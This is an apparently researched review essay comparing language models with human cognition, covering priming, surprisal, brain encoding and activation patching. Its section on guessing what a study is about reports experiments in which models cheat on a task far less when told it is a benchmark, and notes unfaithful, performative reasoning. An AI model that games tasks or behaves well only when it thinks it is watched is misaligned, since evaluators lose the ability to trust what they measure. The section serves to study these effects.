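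Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the test by replacing response times with choices. In one example, the model has to assign "Julia" or "Ben" to each of the words home, office, parent, management, salary and wedding. GPT-4 often gave Julia home, parent and wedding, and gave Ben the rest. When the researchers asked it directly whether women are bad at management, it advised against stereotypes. For this example, the score is

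score = share of home words given to Julia + share of work words given to Ben − 1

A fully stereotyped answer scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and random answers average 0. A model that assigned everything to Julia would score 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so a preference for one name doesn't count as bias.

Ku and colleagues infer that GPT-4 internally associates women with domestic life, and that training on human feedback hides the association without removing it. The model's choices could have other causes. A model that has to assign "wedding" to one of two names, given no other information about either, may choose the pairing that is more common in text. It could have learned that the pairing is common without judging real women by it, as a person can know a stereotype and reject it. The task also looks like a puzzle with a right answer, and the stereotype is the most obvious candidate. Ku and colleagues add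 that these associations affect the models' later decisions, which is evidence of more than knowledge of a stereotype.

The score also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models showed less measured bias when they reasoned first than when they answered immediately, though not in every case. This suggests that the test measures how an association affects answers under particular conditions, rather than simply detecting a fixed association. "Implicit" is also a little misleading here, since the model states its choice openly, whereas a person taking the original test reveals a bias through delays of a fraction of a second.

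### Mixing up colours and shapes

If people glimpse a red square and a blue circle, they sometimes report a red circle. Psychologists call this an illusory conjunction, and it suggests that the mind represents colour and shape separately and has to work out which belongs with which. A simplified example shows how the confusion arises. Suppose a system represents a scene by adding up the representations of the objects in it:

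| Scene | One entry per feature (red, green, T, L) | One entry per combination (red T, red L, green T, green L) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A red T and a green L | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| A green T and a red L | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

If a system stores one entry per feature, it represents the two scenes identically. Storing one entry per combination makes them easy to tell apart but takes far more entries. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 entries instead of 20. The per-feature format, which is called compositional, can also represent new combinations. People can mostly avoid confusing such scenes by attending to one object at a time.

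Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, looked for the same errors in models that process images as well as text. According to Ku and colleagues' summary, the models easily found an object that differed from all the others in one feature. They did worse when only a combination of features set the target apart, as with a green L among red Ls and green Ts, and worse still when there were more objects. They also had trouble counting more than a few objects, as people do when they have no time to count one by one. When the models described several objects, they attached features to the wrong ones, more often in scenes where the features were easier to confuse.

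These results suggest that the models use compositional representations and process many objects at once. The best evidence is the link between errors and shared features, because blurry vision or a general weakness with crowded images would not obviously predict which scenes cause trouble. Other causes could still contribute. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) points out that weaker models often answer "false" by default when asked whether an object is present, so they score well when it is absent and badly when it is present, whatever their representations are like. In the same paper, adding visual structure to images raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's search score in three-dimensional scenes from 0.80 to 0.86. The structure may have helped the model deal with one part of the image at a time, or it may just have made the objects easier to locate.

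*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) then examined the internal states of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. If the model's representations are compositional, its internal states for a green T and a red T should be partly alike because both contain a T. In the simplified example, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.5 if they have one entry per feature and 0 if they have one entry per combination. The researchers measured these similarities for every combination of colour and shape. They also compared searches in which some of the other objects shared a feature with the target and some shared none. They conclude that interference between overlapping representations causes the errors. The psychologists' inference from behaviour therefore seems to have been right, at least for this model.

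### Grammar that carries over

After hearing "The teacher gave the book to the student", people are more likely to say "The chef sent the cake to the waiter" than after hearing "The teacher gave the student the book". This effect is called structural priming. The sentence people hear and the one they then say are about different things, so psychologists infer that people represent a sentence's structure separately from its content, and that the structure stays active for a while.

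A language model doesn't have to say anything for researchers to run this experiment. They can put one sentence in front of another and read off the probability that the model gives to the second:

priming = ln P(target after the same structure) − ln P(target after the other structure)

If the first probability is twice the second, the effect is ln 2, or about 0.69. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that transformers show structural priming, and presents this as evidence that they encode abstract structure to some degree.

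Repeated words could also explain the priming, since the first and second example sentences both contain "to", and a model that has just seen a word tends to expect it again. Repetition strengthens priming in people too, as *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) notes, so its influence doesn't rule out a structural effect, but researchers have to separate the two. One way is to put the first sentence in one language and the second in another, as *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) did. Priming appeared in all the experiments within one language and in most of those across languages. Repeated words can hardly explain the priming across languages, since the two sentences share few words, if any.

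It is less clear how abstract the structure is. "Gave the book to the student" and "sent the cake to the waiter" have the same grammatical tree, but they also have the same sequence of verb, noun, preposition and noun. A model that tracked only the order of word classes would also show priming, including between languages with similar word order. Models may have learned priming because people reuse structures when they write, so predicting that reuse helps predict text. Such a model would still have to represent structure, because it must detect a structure to predict that it will recur.

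Priming has one advantage over a probe, because it shows that information from the first sentence affects what the model predicts next.

### Length of reasoning as a response time

If the length of a model's written reasoning corresponds to a person's response time, the two should be correlated. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of tokens that the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote on a problem with the time people took to solve it. Within a task, the correlation across problems averaged 0.57. Across the seven task averages, the correlation was 0.97, although one or two tasks can make a large difference with only seven points.

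The length of the question can produce such a correlation by itself. A longer problem takes people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of choosing between possible explanations, the correlation between a problem's length and people's response times was 0.67. The researchers removed the effect of length with a partial correlation:

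r(xy, without z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose reasoning length and response time correlate at 0.6, and question length correlates at 0.5 with reasoning length and at 0.67 with response time. Controlling for question length then gives a partial correlation of about 0.41, nearly a third lower. In the study itself, a clear relation remained after this correction for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

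*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) recounts several critical letters that De Varda's paper drew in 2026. Ivan Vankov and colleagues changed GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning-effort setting and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also reasoned at length about problems as simple as 2 + 2, and they suspected that it had learned to be wordy. Yueqing Hu, who wrote *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* with Wang, argued in a letter that the reasoning may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model write what follows but doesn't faithfully report its computations.

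De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of the reasoning can be informative even if the reasoning isn't faithful, and that they had never treated it as a transcript of the model's thinking. One of the researchers told MIT's McGovern Institute that the reasoning text often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, so the real computation probably happens in a format other than language.

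Researchers can use a model's hidden states to find out how much of its written reasoning is for show. *Reasoning Theater*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied probes to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B while they reasoned. On easy questions that mainly required recall, a probe could predict the final answer from the hidden states long before the text revealed it. On difficult science questions that required several steps, the text seemed to reflect genuine progress towards an answer. Stopping the reasoning once the probe predicted an answer with high confidence reduced the number of tokens by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy.

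These results can support both sides of the dispute. Some of the reasoning is for show, so the total number of tokens overstates the work a model does on an easy problem. But if padding makes up more of the text on easy problems, the number of tokens before a probe can read the answer should track difficulty even better than the total does. That number might also be a better counterpart to human response time, since people usually respond soon after deciding.

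Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models on six tasks at three effort settings, and reasoning length correlated equally well with people's response times at all three. They interpret this as a sign that the models learned in training how much to write on each problem. But the effort setting barely changed the length of the reasoning, so by their own standard the unchanged correlations are uninformative. Their arithmetic results are more persuasive. In 47 of 48 comparisons between an easier and a harder kind of problem, such as adding two numbers and adding three, the models wrote more on the harder kind. Carrying made people reliably slower when a sum was in digits but not when it was in words, and the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning followed the same pattern, which general wordiness would not produce.

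Hu and Wang cite another result that counts against attributing the correlation to general wordiness. When developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's reasoning, the smaller model still writes long explanations, but in one study the average correlation with people's response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

Dujmović objected in another of the letters that none of this shows that models solve the problems as people do. De Varda and colleagues accept this and claim only that both people and models put more effort into problems that demand more. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) suggests that this could happen without a shared method if both have adapted to the same tasks. Reasoning length can therefore help to show which problems are hard for a model, but it is less informative about the steps that make them hard.

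### Guessing what a study is about

People in experiments often try to work out what the researcher wants, and some act accordingly. Psychologists call the cues they respond to "demand characteristics". For example, most people asked directly about prejudice know which answer sounds acceptable. Researchers therefore disguise the purpose of a study or measure something that is hard for participants to control, such as response time.

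Language models can also guess that they are in an experiment. They have probably read about most of the classic experiments, including the expected results, and a prompt about Julia and Ben does little to disguise one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds to the evidence that recent models often suspect they are being tested.

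A model's suspicion that it is being tested may matter less than what it thinks the test measures. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how six models at OpenAI behaved when they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its performance if the description was correct and worsened it if the description was wrong. The models also did worse in the evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong purpose. So a model that suspects a test won't necessarily look better than it is, and it may fail because it has misjudged what the test measures.

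The effect differs greatly between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tested models on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding the sentence reduced the share of attempts in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, but the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

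Psychologists can ask participants afterwards what they thought a study was about, but participants may be too polite to admit that they guessed its purpose. Models that reason in writing sometimes state their guess without being asked, but their written reasoning can also leave out a guess that affected the answer. A more reliable check is to give the same task with different stated purposes, as Hsu and Arnesen did. The Julia and Ben score would be better evidence of an underlying association if it stayed the same whether the instructions presented the task as a vocabulary exercise, a logic puzzle or a study of bias.

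Some experiments give a model fewer cues about which response is wanted. In the forced-choice task, the model chooses whether "leash" or "banana" goes better with "dog", and neither answer is more flattering than the other. In structural priming, researchers measure the probabilities the model assigns to ordinary sentences, without asking it a question or giving it instructions.

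## Predicting reading times and brain activity from internal states

Reading is another task with no flattering answer. People read or listen to a story while researchers time them or record their brains, and a language model processes the same words. Researchers then try to predict the human measurements from the model. The measurements differ between studies, but the procedure is much the same:

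1. Give people and a model the same text.
2. Record a human measurement for each word or sentence.
3. Take a quantity from the model at the same place in the text, either from its output or from one of its layers.
4. Fit a regression from the model's quantity to the human measurement on part of the text, and test it on the rest.

A regression with enough weights can fit anything, including noise, so the test on unseen text matters a great deal.

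### Surprisal

The usual quantity in reading studies is surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −ln P(word, given the text before it)

Suppose a text begins "She put the letter in the", and a model gives "envelope" a probability of 0.5 and "freezer" a probability of 0.001. The words' surprisals are 0.69 and 6.91. If a word consists of several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals, because their probabilities multiply.

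Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that the effort of processing a word grows with its surprisal. Most reading studies rely on this linking hypothesis. If each unit of surprisal added 4 milliseconds to reading time, readers would spend about 25 milliseconds longer on "freezer" than on "envelope". A drop in probability from 0.5 to 0.25 should slow readers as much as a drop from 0.002 to 0.001, since both add 0.69 to the surprisal. Riccio and Maturo (2026) cite good support for this in *The Depth of a Prediction*. In a 2024 study of more than 2.2 million measurements from six English datasets, reading time rose linearly with surprisal, and a 2023 study found that surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages.

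Readers also take longer on long and rare words in any context, and trouble with one word often slows reading of the next, an effect psychologists call spillover. A typical regression therefore includes the length, frequency and surprisal of the current word and of the two before it. To see what surprisal contributes, researchers fit the regression with and without it and compare the log-likelihoods, which measure how probable the observed reading times are under each version.

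### Larger models predict readers less well

Among older and smaller language models, those that predicted text better generally also predicted human reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite for 17 transformers from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read the ten stories in Natural Stories one word at a time, pressing a button for each new word, and eye movements from ten people who read newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model's surprisal most improved the regression used to predict reading times, and the improvement shrank as the models grew.

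The regressions made their worst errors on certain kinds of words. With surprisal from larger models, they predicted reading times that were too short for nouns and adjectives, especially names. A large model may give "Gödel" a probability close to 1 after "the logician Kurt", while many readers have never heard of him and slow down. To compensate, the regressions predicted times that were too long for words like "and" or "would". Oh and Schuler conclude that larger models have memorised too much text to predict words as people do.

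Earlier studies found that surprisal also severely underestimates how much sentences with difficult grammar slow people down. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people stumble at "fell" because they have taken "raced" for the main verb. Surprisal rises there, but too little to match the slowdown.

### Surprisal from earlier layers

All these results used the models' final output. Shah and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance where in a model surprisal should be taken from. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) calculated surprisal at every layer of more than twenty open models, using both the logit lens and the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer's coordinates.

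They compared the results with several human measures. Gaze duration is how long the eyes stay on a word when first reading it. In the Maze task, a person builds a sentence by repeatedly choosing which of two words can come next. The N400 is a change in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The table gives the improvement in log-likelihood (times 1,000) with the logit lens, averaged over the models. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

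| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze duration, editorials | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Button presses, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| N400, one of several datasets | 0.9 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 23.2 | 27.7 |

Early layers were better at predicting gaze durations and button-press times, while late layers were better at predicting Maze task times and the N400. The two rows for Natural Stories are the most informative because the text is the same and only the human task differs.

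Using each model's best layer also mostly removed the disadvantage of large models, which then predicted the human data as well as smaller models or better. Larger models have more layers to choose from, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In models with at least a billion parameters, typically about 80% of the layers beat the best final-layer score in the same model family.

The pattern has exceptions. For one set of sentences, late layers predicted even gaze durations best, perhaps because the sentences were complicated. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reports that shallow layers matched natural reading and deeper ones matched trouble with difficult syntax, which fits this explanation. For another dataset, the first layers matched the N400 best under the logit lens, but the last layers matched it best under the tuned lens, so the choice of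 lens can reverse a result. In a test with 13 languages, the final layer was again rarely the best, but larger models still did worse in several of them. Riccio and Maturo note that Kuribayashi's team measured the fit on the same text they had used to fit the regressions.

Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that a layer might match a human measure because both use a similar amount of context. Surprisal from early layers resembles the surprisal of a bigram model, which looks only at the previous word, while later layers make more use of the context. People have limited memory and may use only part of the context when they read quickly, but the Maze task forces them to use more. This explanation doesn't require the order of the layers to correspond to the passing of time in a brain, with early layers matching what happens in a reader's first 200 milliseconds and later ones matching what happens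 afterwards.

### How a prediction develops

Other researchers have looked at how a prediction changes from layer to layer. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested questions with a tempting wrong answer. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much bigger. At each layer they used the logit lens to compare the two answers:

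preference = ln P(Springfield) − ln P(Chicago)

A model with preferences of −1, −3 and 2 at three successive layers first favours Chicago and then switches to the right answer. One measure is the size of this reversal, which is 3 here, and another is the layer from which the model consistently favours the right answer.

On average, the models settled on the right answer later when there was a tempting alternative. Which answer a model favoured along the way depended on its size. In averages plotted for three models, the small GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 favoured the capital throughout, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 switched from the tempting city to the capital.

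They then asked whether such measures predict human difficulty. They logged the keystrokes of 56 people typing the names of capitals, and reused data from other tasks, including one in which 108 people moved a mouse to classify animals such as whales. Their baseline regression already contained four measures from the model's final output, including its uncertainty and the probability of the right answer. Adding a measure of how the prediction had developed improved the regression in many cases, for both language and image recognition, and also when the baseline measures came from a middle layer. But in many other cases the added measures explained almost nothing. They tested so many combinations of models, measures and tasks that the results are better evidence that the course of processing can be informative than that any one measure is a good counterpart to human effort.

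Hu and colleagues had no reading times. Riccio and Maturo filled this gap in November 2026 with a measure they call resolution depth. It is the average depth at which a word's surprisal changes, with larger changes counting for more:

D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the surprisal after layer i, and vᵢ is the depth of the middle of that layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two words go through a model with four layers:

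| | Before layer 1 | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early word | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Late word | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 0.84 |

Both words end with a surprisal of 3, so standard surprisal theory predicts the same reading time. Across eight English datasets and ten models, people read words of the late kind, and the words that followed them, more slowly. The regression already included surprisal from the final layer and from the best other layer, and it was tested on unseen text. The gain in prediction disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers, and untrained networks did not produce it.

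The effect, found in an exploratory analysis, is only about 2% as large as the gain from surprisal. GPT-2's gain depends on one of the eight datasets, and the Pythia models' gain depends on another. If the eight are treated as a sample of all possible datasets, the average gain is no longer clearly above zero.

If the effect is real, it could mean that a word is harder for people to process when predicting it takes more computation, even if its final probability is the same. But it could also mean only that no single layer gives quite the right probability for a human reader, and that the other layers help correct it. Riccio and Maturo say that deciding between these explanations would take experiments that vary the computation while keeping the probability fixed.

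### Encoding models and noise ceilings

Surprisal reduces thousands of numbers to one, whereas an encoding model uses the whole internal state to predict brain activity, with a separate regression for each small block of the brain. Each internal state of GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 1,600 numbers, while a brain dataset may contain only a few hundred sentences. With more numbers than sentences, an ordinary regression could fit the training sentences perfectly and fail on new ones, so researchers use ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

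The score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity on unseen text. Much of this research focuses on the language network, a set of areas, mostly in the left half of the brain, that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words.

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score a model could get on the data. A common method is to predict one person's brain activity from other people's. If that gives a correlation of 0.4 and the model gives 0.2, the model's normalised score is 0.2/0.4, or 50%. A score of 100% means that the model predicts a person's brain activity about as well as other people's activity does. When the ceiling is low, a model can score 100% and still predict little of the recorded activity.

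### The 2021 study

Piantadosi and Hill relied on a 2021 paper by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, who compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. GPT2-XL predicted the recordings best, and on one dataset it explained 100% of the variance that could be explained (the noise ceiling). Schrimpf's team took this as a sign that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word. Networks with random weights also predicted brain activity well, which led to speculation that the transformer's architecture is somewhat brain-like.

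Piantadosi and Hill took the result to suggest that models and brains have similar internal states. This follows only if the brain activity that the model predicts is related to meaning.

### Sentence length and position

Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same three datasets, concentrating on the one where GPT2-XL had reached the ceiling. For that dataset, nine people in one experiment and six in another read short passages in a scanner, with one scan after each sentence.

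Their first criticism concerns the test on unseen text. Schrimpf's team had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so neighbouring sentences from the same passage were often split between the two. fMRI signals change slowly, which makes neighbouring scans alike whatever the sentences mean. To show how much this matters, Feghhi's team built a set of features that encoded only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were, with no information about language. With the random split, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did.

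They then held out whole passages and looked for the simplest features that could predict as well as the model's states. For the network with random weights, a sentence's length in words and its position in the passage were enough. An untrained network's states happen to encode both. The states have a slightly positive average, so summing them over all the tokens in a sentence gives a larger total for a longer sentence. The network also adds a different vector at each position in the text, so the sum depends on where the sentence appears.

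For the trained GPT2-XL, they added features one kind at a time and calculated how much of the model's predictive success the features could account for:

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also a fixed vector for each content word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also the sense of each word (such as which kind of mouse) | 86.2% | 92.5% |
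| Also the sentence's grammatical structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The results on the other two datasets were less favorable to GPT2-XL. In recordings from electrodes in five people's brains, a word's position in its sentence accounted for about 82% of the model's success in predicting them. In the third dataset, where five people listened to stories, GPT2-XL predicted no better than chance when whole stories were held out for testing.

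This is a strong case against the original interpretation, at least for these data. But all three datasets are small, and Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between simple and complex features may be much larger with many hours of recordings from each person.

### Replies and newer results

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), with Schrimpf as a senior author, accepted the criticism of random splits and held out entire topics. This halved the trained models' raw scores on the passage dataset. Random sequences of tokens gave much lower scores than the real text, as they should if the method picks up something about language.

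Holding out topics controls for the similarity of neighbouring scans but not for length and position, because the third sentence of a passage is still the third when the topic changes. Untrained networks scored about half as high as trained models in this test. The paper attributes this to the way transformers combine information from several words, but Feghhi's explanation would also predict part of that score.

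The main experiment tested eight Pythia models against five brain datasets, using 34 copies of each model saved during training. The models predicted brain activity about as well as an untrained network until about 128 million tokens of training. Their scores then rose steeply, peaked at between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or fell for the rest of the 300 billion, even though the models kept getting better at predicting text. Their fit to people's reading times also declined over that period, in line with what Oh and Schuler found for large models. Larger models had no reliable advantage in predicting brain activity when the researchers used the same number of units from each.

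AlKhamissi's team also compared the brain scores with tests of formal competence, which is knowledge of grammar, such as which verb form goes with a subject, and functional competence, which is the use of language together with world knowledge and reasoning. The brain scores followed formal competence much more closely, and functional competence kept growing after the brain scores levelled off. The researchers conclude that models develop abilities beyond those of the language network, which mainly handles the structure of language, and that other brain areas might match what the models learn later.

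Both curves rise early and then flatten, but models surely learn other things early besides grammar. Knowledge of common words might follow a similar course, and Feghhi's results suggest that it contributes a lot to the fit. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) offers some further support for grammar, though. It found that trained models predict the two halves of the brain unequally well, and that this asymmetry develops in step with formal competence but not with arithmetic. Sentence length stays the same throughout training, so length alone can't easily explain why the asymmetry appears.

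Other studies suggest that simple features do not fully explain the match between language models and brain activity. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva controlled for information about individual words and for success at predicting the next word, and still found some match in language areas. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models that researchers altered to predict brain activity poorly while keeping their ability to model text. These models did worse on linguistic tests than control models whose match with the brain was preserved, though the difference varied across areas of linguistics.

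The most demanding test used an encoding model built on GPT to find new sentences that would strongly activate or suppress the language network. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the model's predictions held in people who had not taken part before. It is hard to see how a model could do this by exploiting the similarity of neighbouring scans. But the response depended mostly on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was, and neither property reveals much about which concepts the sentence contains.

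These results do not show that brains and models work alike. If they matched because both predict the next word, one might expect the layers that best predict brain activity to also be especially good at predicting words. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested this with people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The models predicted brain activity in all three languages, and well beyond the classical language areas. But how well each layer predicted brain activity did not follow surprisal or a measure of how far the layer compresses its information. The paper concludes that the match is more robust than previously thought but less informative about shared mechanisms. Stable correspondences between the meanings of individual words might explain the match.

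### Shared information and shared relations

An encoding model can predict a brain very well even if the model and the brain arrange concepts differently. Suppose a model has these states for four words, and a block of the brain is active for animals and inactive for vehicles:

| Word | Model's state | Brain activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dog | (10, 1) | 1 |
| cat | (−10, 1) | 1 |
| car | (10, −1) | −1 |
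| bus | (−10, −1) | −1 |

A regression that gives the first number a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1 predicts the brain perfectly. Yet in the model, "dog" is 2 units from "car" and 20 units from "cat". The regression has found information that the two systems share, and has ignored the relations between the model's states. (RSA would make the opposite mistake if the model's later layers use only the second number.)

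Surprisal is an even less direct measure of relations between concepts. A model needs some connection between "letter" and "envelope" to predict one after the other, but surprisal is a single number, so two models that represent freezers quite differently could assign "freezer" the same surprisal.

So the brain evidence that Piantadosi and Hill cited supports them less directly than they suggest. But Feghhi's reanalysis isn't entirely bad for them. Unlike sentence length and position, a fixed vector for each word is related to concepts, because it places words with similar uses close together. Adding these vectors accounted for another 42 percentage points of GPT2-XL's success in one experiment and 29 in the other. This undermines the idea that brains and transformers process context in the same way much more than the idea that they share information about what words mean. It also means that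 most of the effect hardly requires a large language model.

The language network may also be the wrong place to look. If AlKhamissi's team is right that it mainly handles linguistic structure, then much of the role of "postage stamp", such as the knowledge that you can buy one with a credit card, may lie elsewhere in the brain. A model could match the language network perfectly and still lack that knowledge.

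Testing whether relations are shared requires comparing relations as well as predictions. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) did both in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by the brain, to record the brain activity of one person telling eight stories in Mandarin and 22 people listening to them. Twenty other people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the 766 nouns and verbs in the stories on ten dimensions, including movement, space, emotion and animacy (how much a word has to do with living things). The researchers estimated which part of the speaker's brain activity was associated with each dimension and used it to predict the listeners' activity.

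Overall, the models' ratings predicted the listeners' responses about as well as the human ratings did. But Hong's team found differences between models and people that the overall scores didn't show when they compared how the ten dimensions related to each other in these predictions. Animacy differed most, and emotion and socialness also diverged. The more capable models were generally closer to the human pattern, but not on emotion.

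The study still doesn't compare relations between concepts inside a model, because the ratings are answers to prompts rather than hidden states, and the relations are between ten broad dimensions rather than between words such as "dog" and "cat". For all five models, adding the model's emotion ratings to the human ratings improved the prediction of listeners' brain activity. Hong and colleagues count this as divergence from people, because the human ratings did not contain the added information. But since that information helped to predict human brain activity, the models may have picked up something about emotional words that the average of twenty raters missed.

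## Changing internal states to find out what they do

Information in a model's hidden states can help predict brain activity even if the model never uses it. This matters for Piantadosi and Hill's argument because a state's conceptual role depends on what the state does. If a state carries information about postage stamps but doesn't affect the model's later inferences, it plays no part in the model's concept of a stamp. Researchers find out what a state does by changing it and observing the model's output.

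### Information that a model doesn't use

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first encodes whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the second encodes whether the subject is a living thing. If the next layer multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 0, a probe can read both perfectly, but changing the second will never change the output.

A real model's internal states can easily contain information the model doesn't use. Feghhi's team found that even an untrained network's states encode the length of a sentence, although the network can't do anything useful with it. In a trained model, each layer adds to the vector without erasing what was there, so information can remain after the model no longer uses it.

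Lampinen and colleagues, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, count a pattern of activity as a representation only if the system uses the information in it. Their test is whether changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour as expected.

### Activation patching

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used pairs of sentences like these:

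- I know who the man liked
- I know that the man liked

The sentence with "who" is complete, so a full stop can follow. The one with "that" still needs an object, such as "him". Activation patching can find out which internal states carry this difference:

1. Run the model on the "who" sentence and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the "that" sentence and note the probabilities of a full stop and of "him".
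3. Run the "that" sentence again, but at one layer replace the state at one word, say "man", with the saved state from the "who" sentence. Let the model compute everything else as usual.
4. Compare the new probabilities with those from step 2.

Suppose changing the state raises the probability of a full stop from 0.05 to 0.30 and lowers that of "him" from 0.40 to 0.10. The odds of a full stop against "him" rise 24-fold, from 1:8 to 3:1. The word "man" is the same in both sentences, so its state can differ only because attention brought in information from "who" or "that". The change in the output shows that later layers use this information.

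Researchers repeat the procedure for every layer and position to see which route the information takes. Replacing the state at "who" or "that" before the first layer just swaps the words. Replacing the state at "man" after the last layer has no effect on the word after "liked", because no attention step remains to pass the information on.

A whole state differs from another in many ways at once, so Boguraev and colleagues changed it along one direction only:

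new state = b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here b is the state from the sentence being changed, s is the state from the other sentence, and a is a direction, written as a vector of length 1. If b is (5, 0), s is (0, 10) and a is (0.6, 0.8), then s · a is 8 and b · a is 3, so the new state is (5, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8, 4). It matches s along a and is otherwise the same as b. They used distributed alignment search to find a suitable direction. This method keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts a until the swap produces the expected output as reliably as possible.

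### Ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders

Ablation removes information instead of replacing it. The simplest way is to set some of the numbers in the model's states, often called units, to zero. But if a unit normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero may do damage just because that value is so unusual. Researchers therefore often use the unit's average value, or its value on a different sentence.

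Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to an internal state. If the direction separates polite text from rude text, adding it should make the output more polite, and subtracting it should make the output ruder. The researcher chooses the size of the multiple, and too large a multiple can turn the output into nonsense.

Single units are often poor targets because they respond to unrelated things. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, mention one that responded to the meanings of songs, objects in containers and historical dates. They used the features of sparse autoencoders instead. For a state x, the list of features f and the rebuilt state x̂ are:

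f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂f + b₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the autoencoder learns the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ in training. A researcher can then set one feature to zero or to a high value and see how the language model's output changes. Since a feature is zero on most text, setting it to zero is less artificial than setting a unit to zero.

A large model has too many units to test one by one. Attribution patching estimates all their effects at once. For each unit, it multiplies the difference in the unit's value between two sentences by the output's sensitivity to that unit. If the values are 2 and 0.5, and the output score rises by 0.4 for each increase of 1 in the unit's value, the estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. This assumes that the output changes linearly with the unit's value, so careful researchers then check the units that seem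 most important by changing them.

### Lesions, stimulation and localisers

Neuroscientists also learn from interventions. Ablation resembles a lesion, such as the damage from a stroke, and steering resembles stimulating part of the brain. Ku and colleagues match activation patching with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off. But nobody can copy the activity of a group of neurons from one moment to another, the way patching copies a hidden state.

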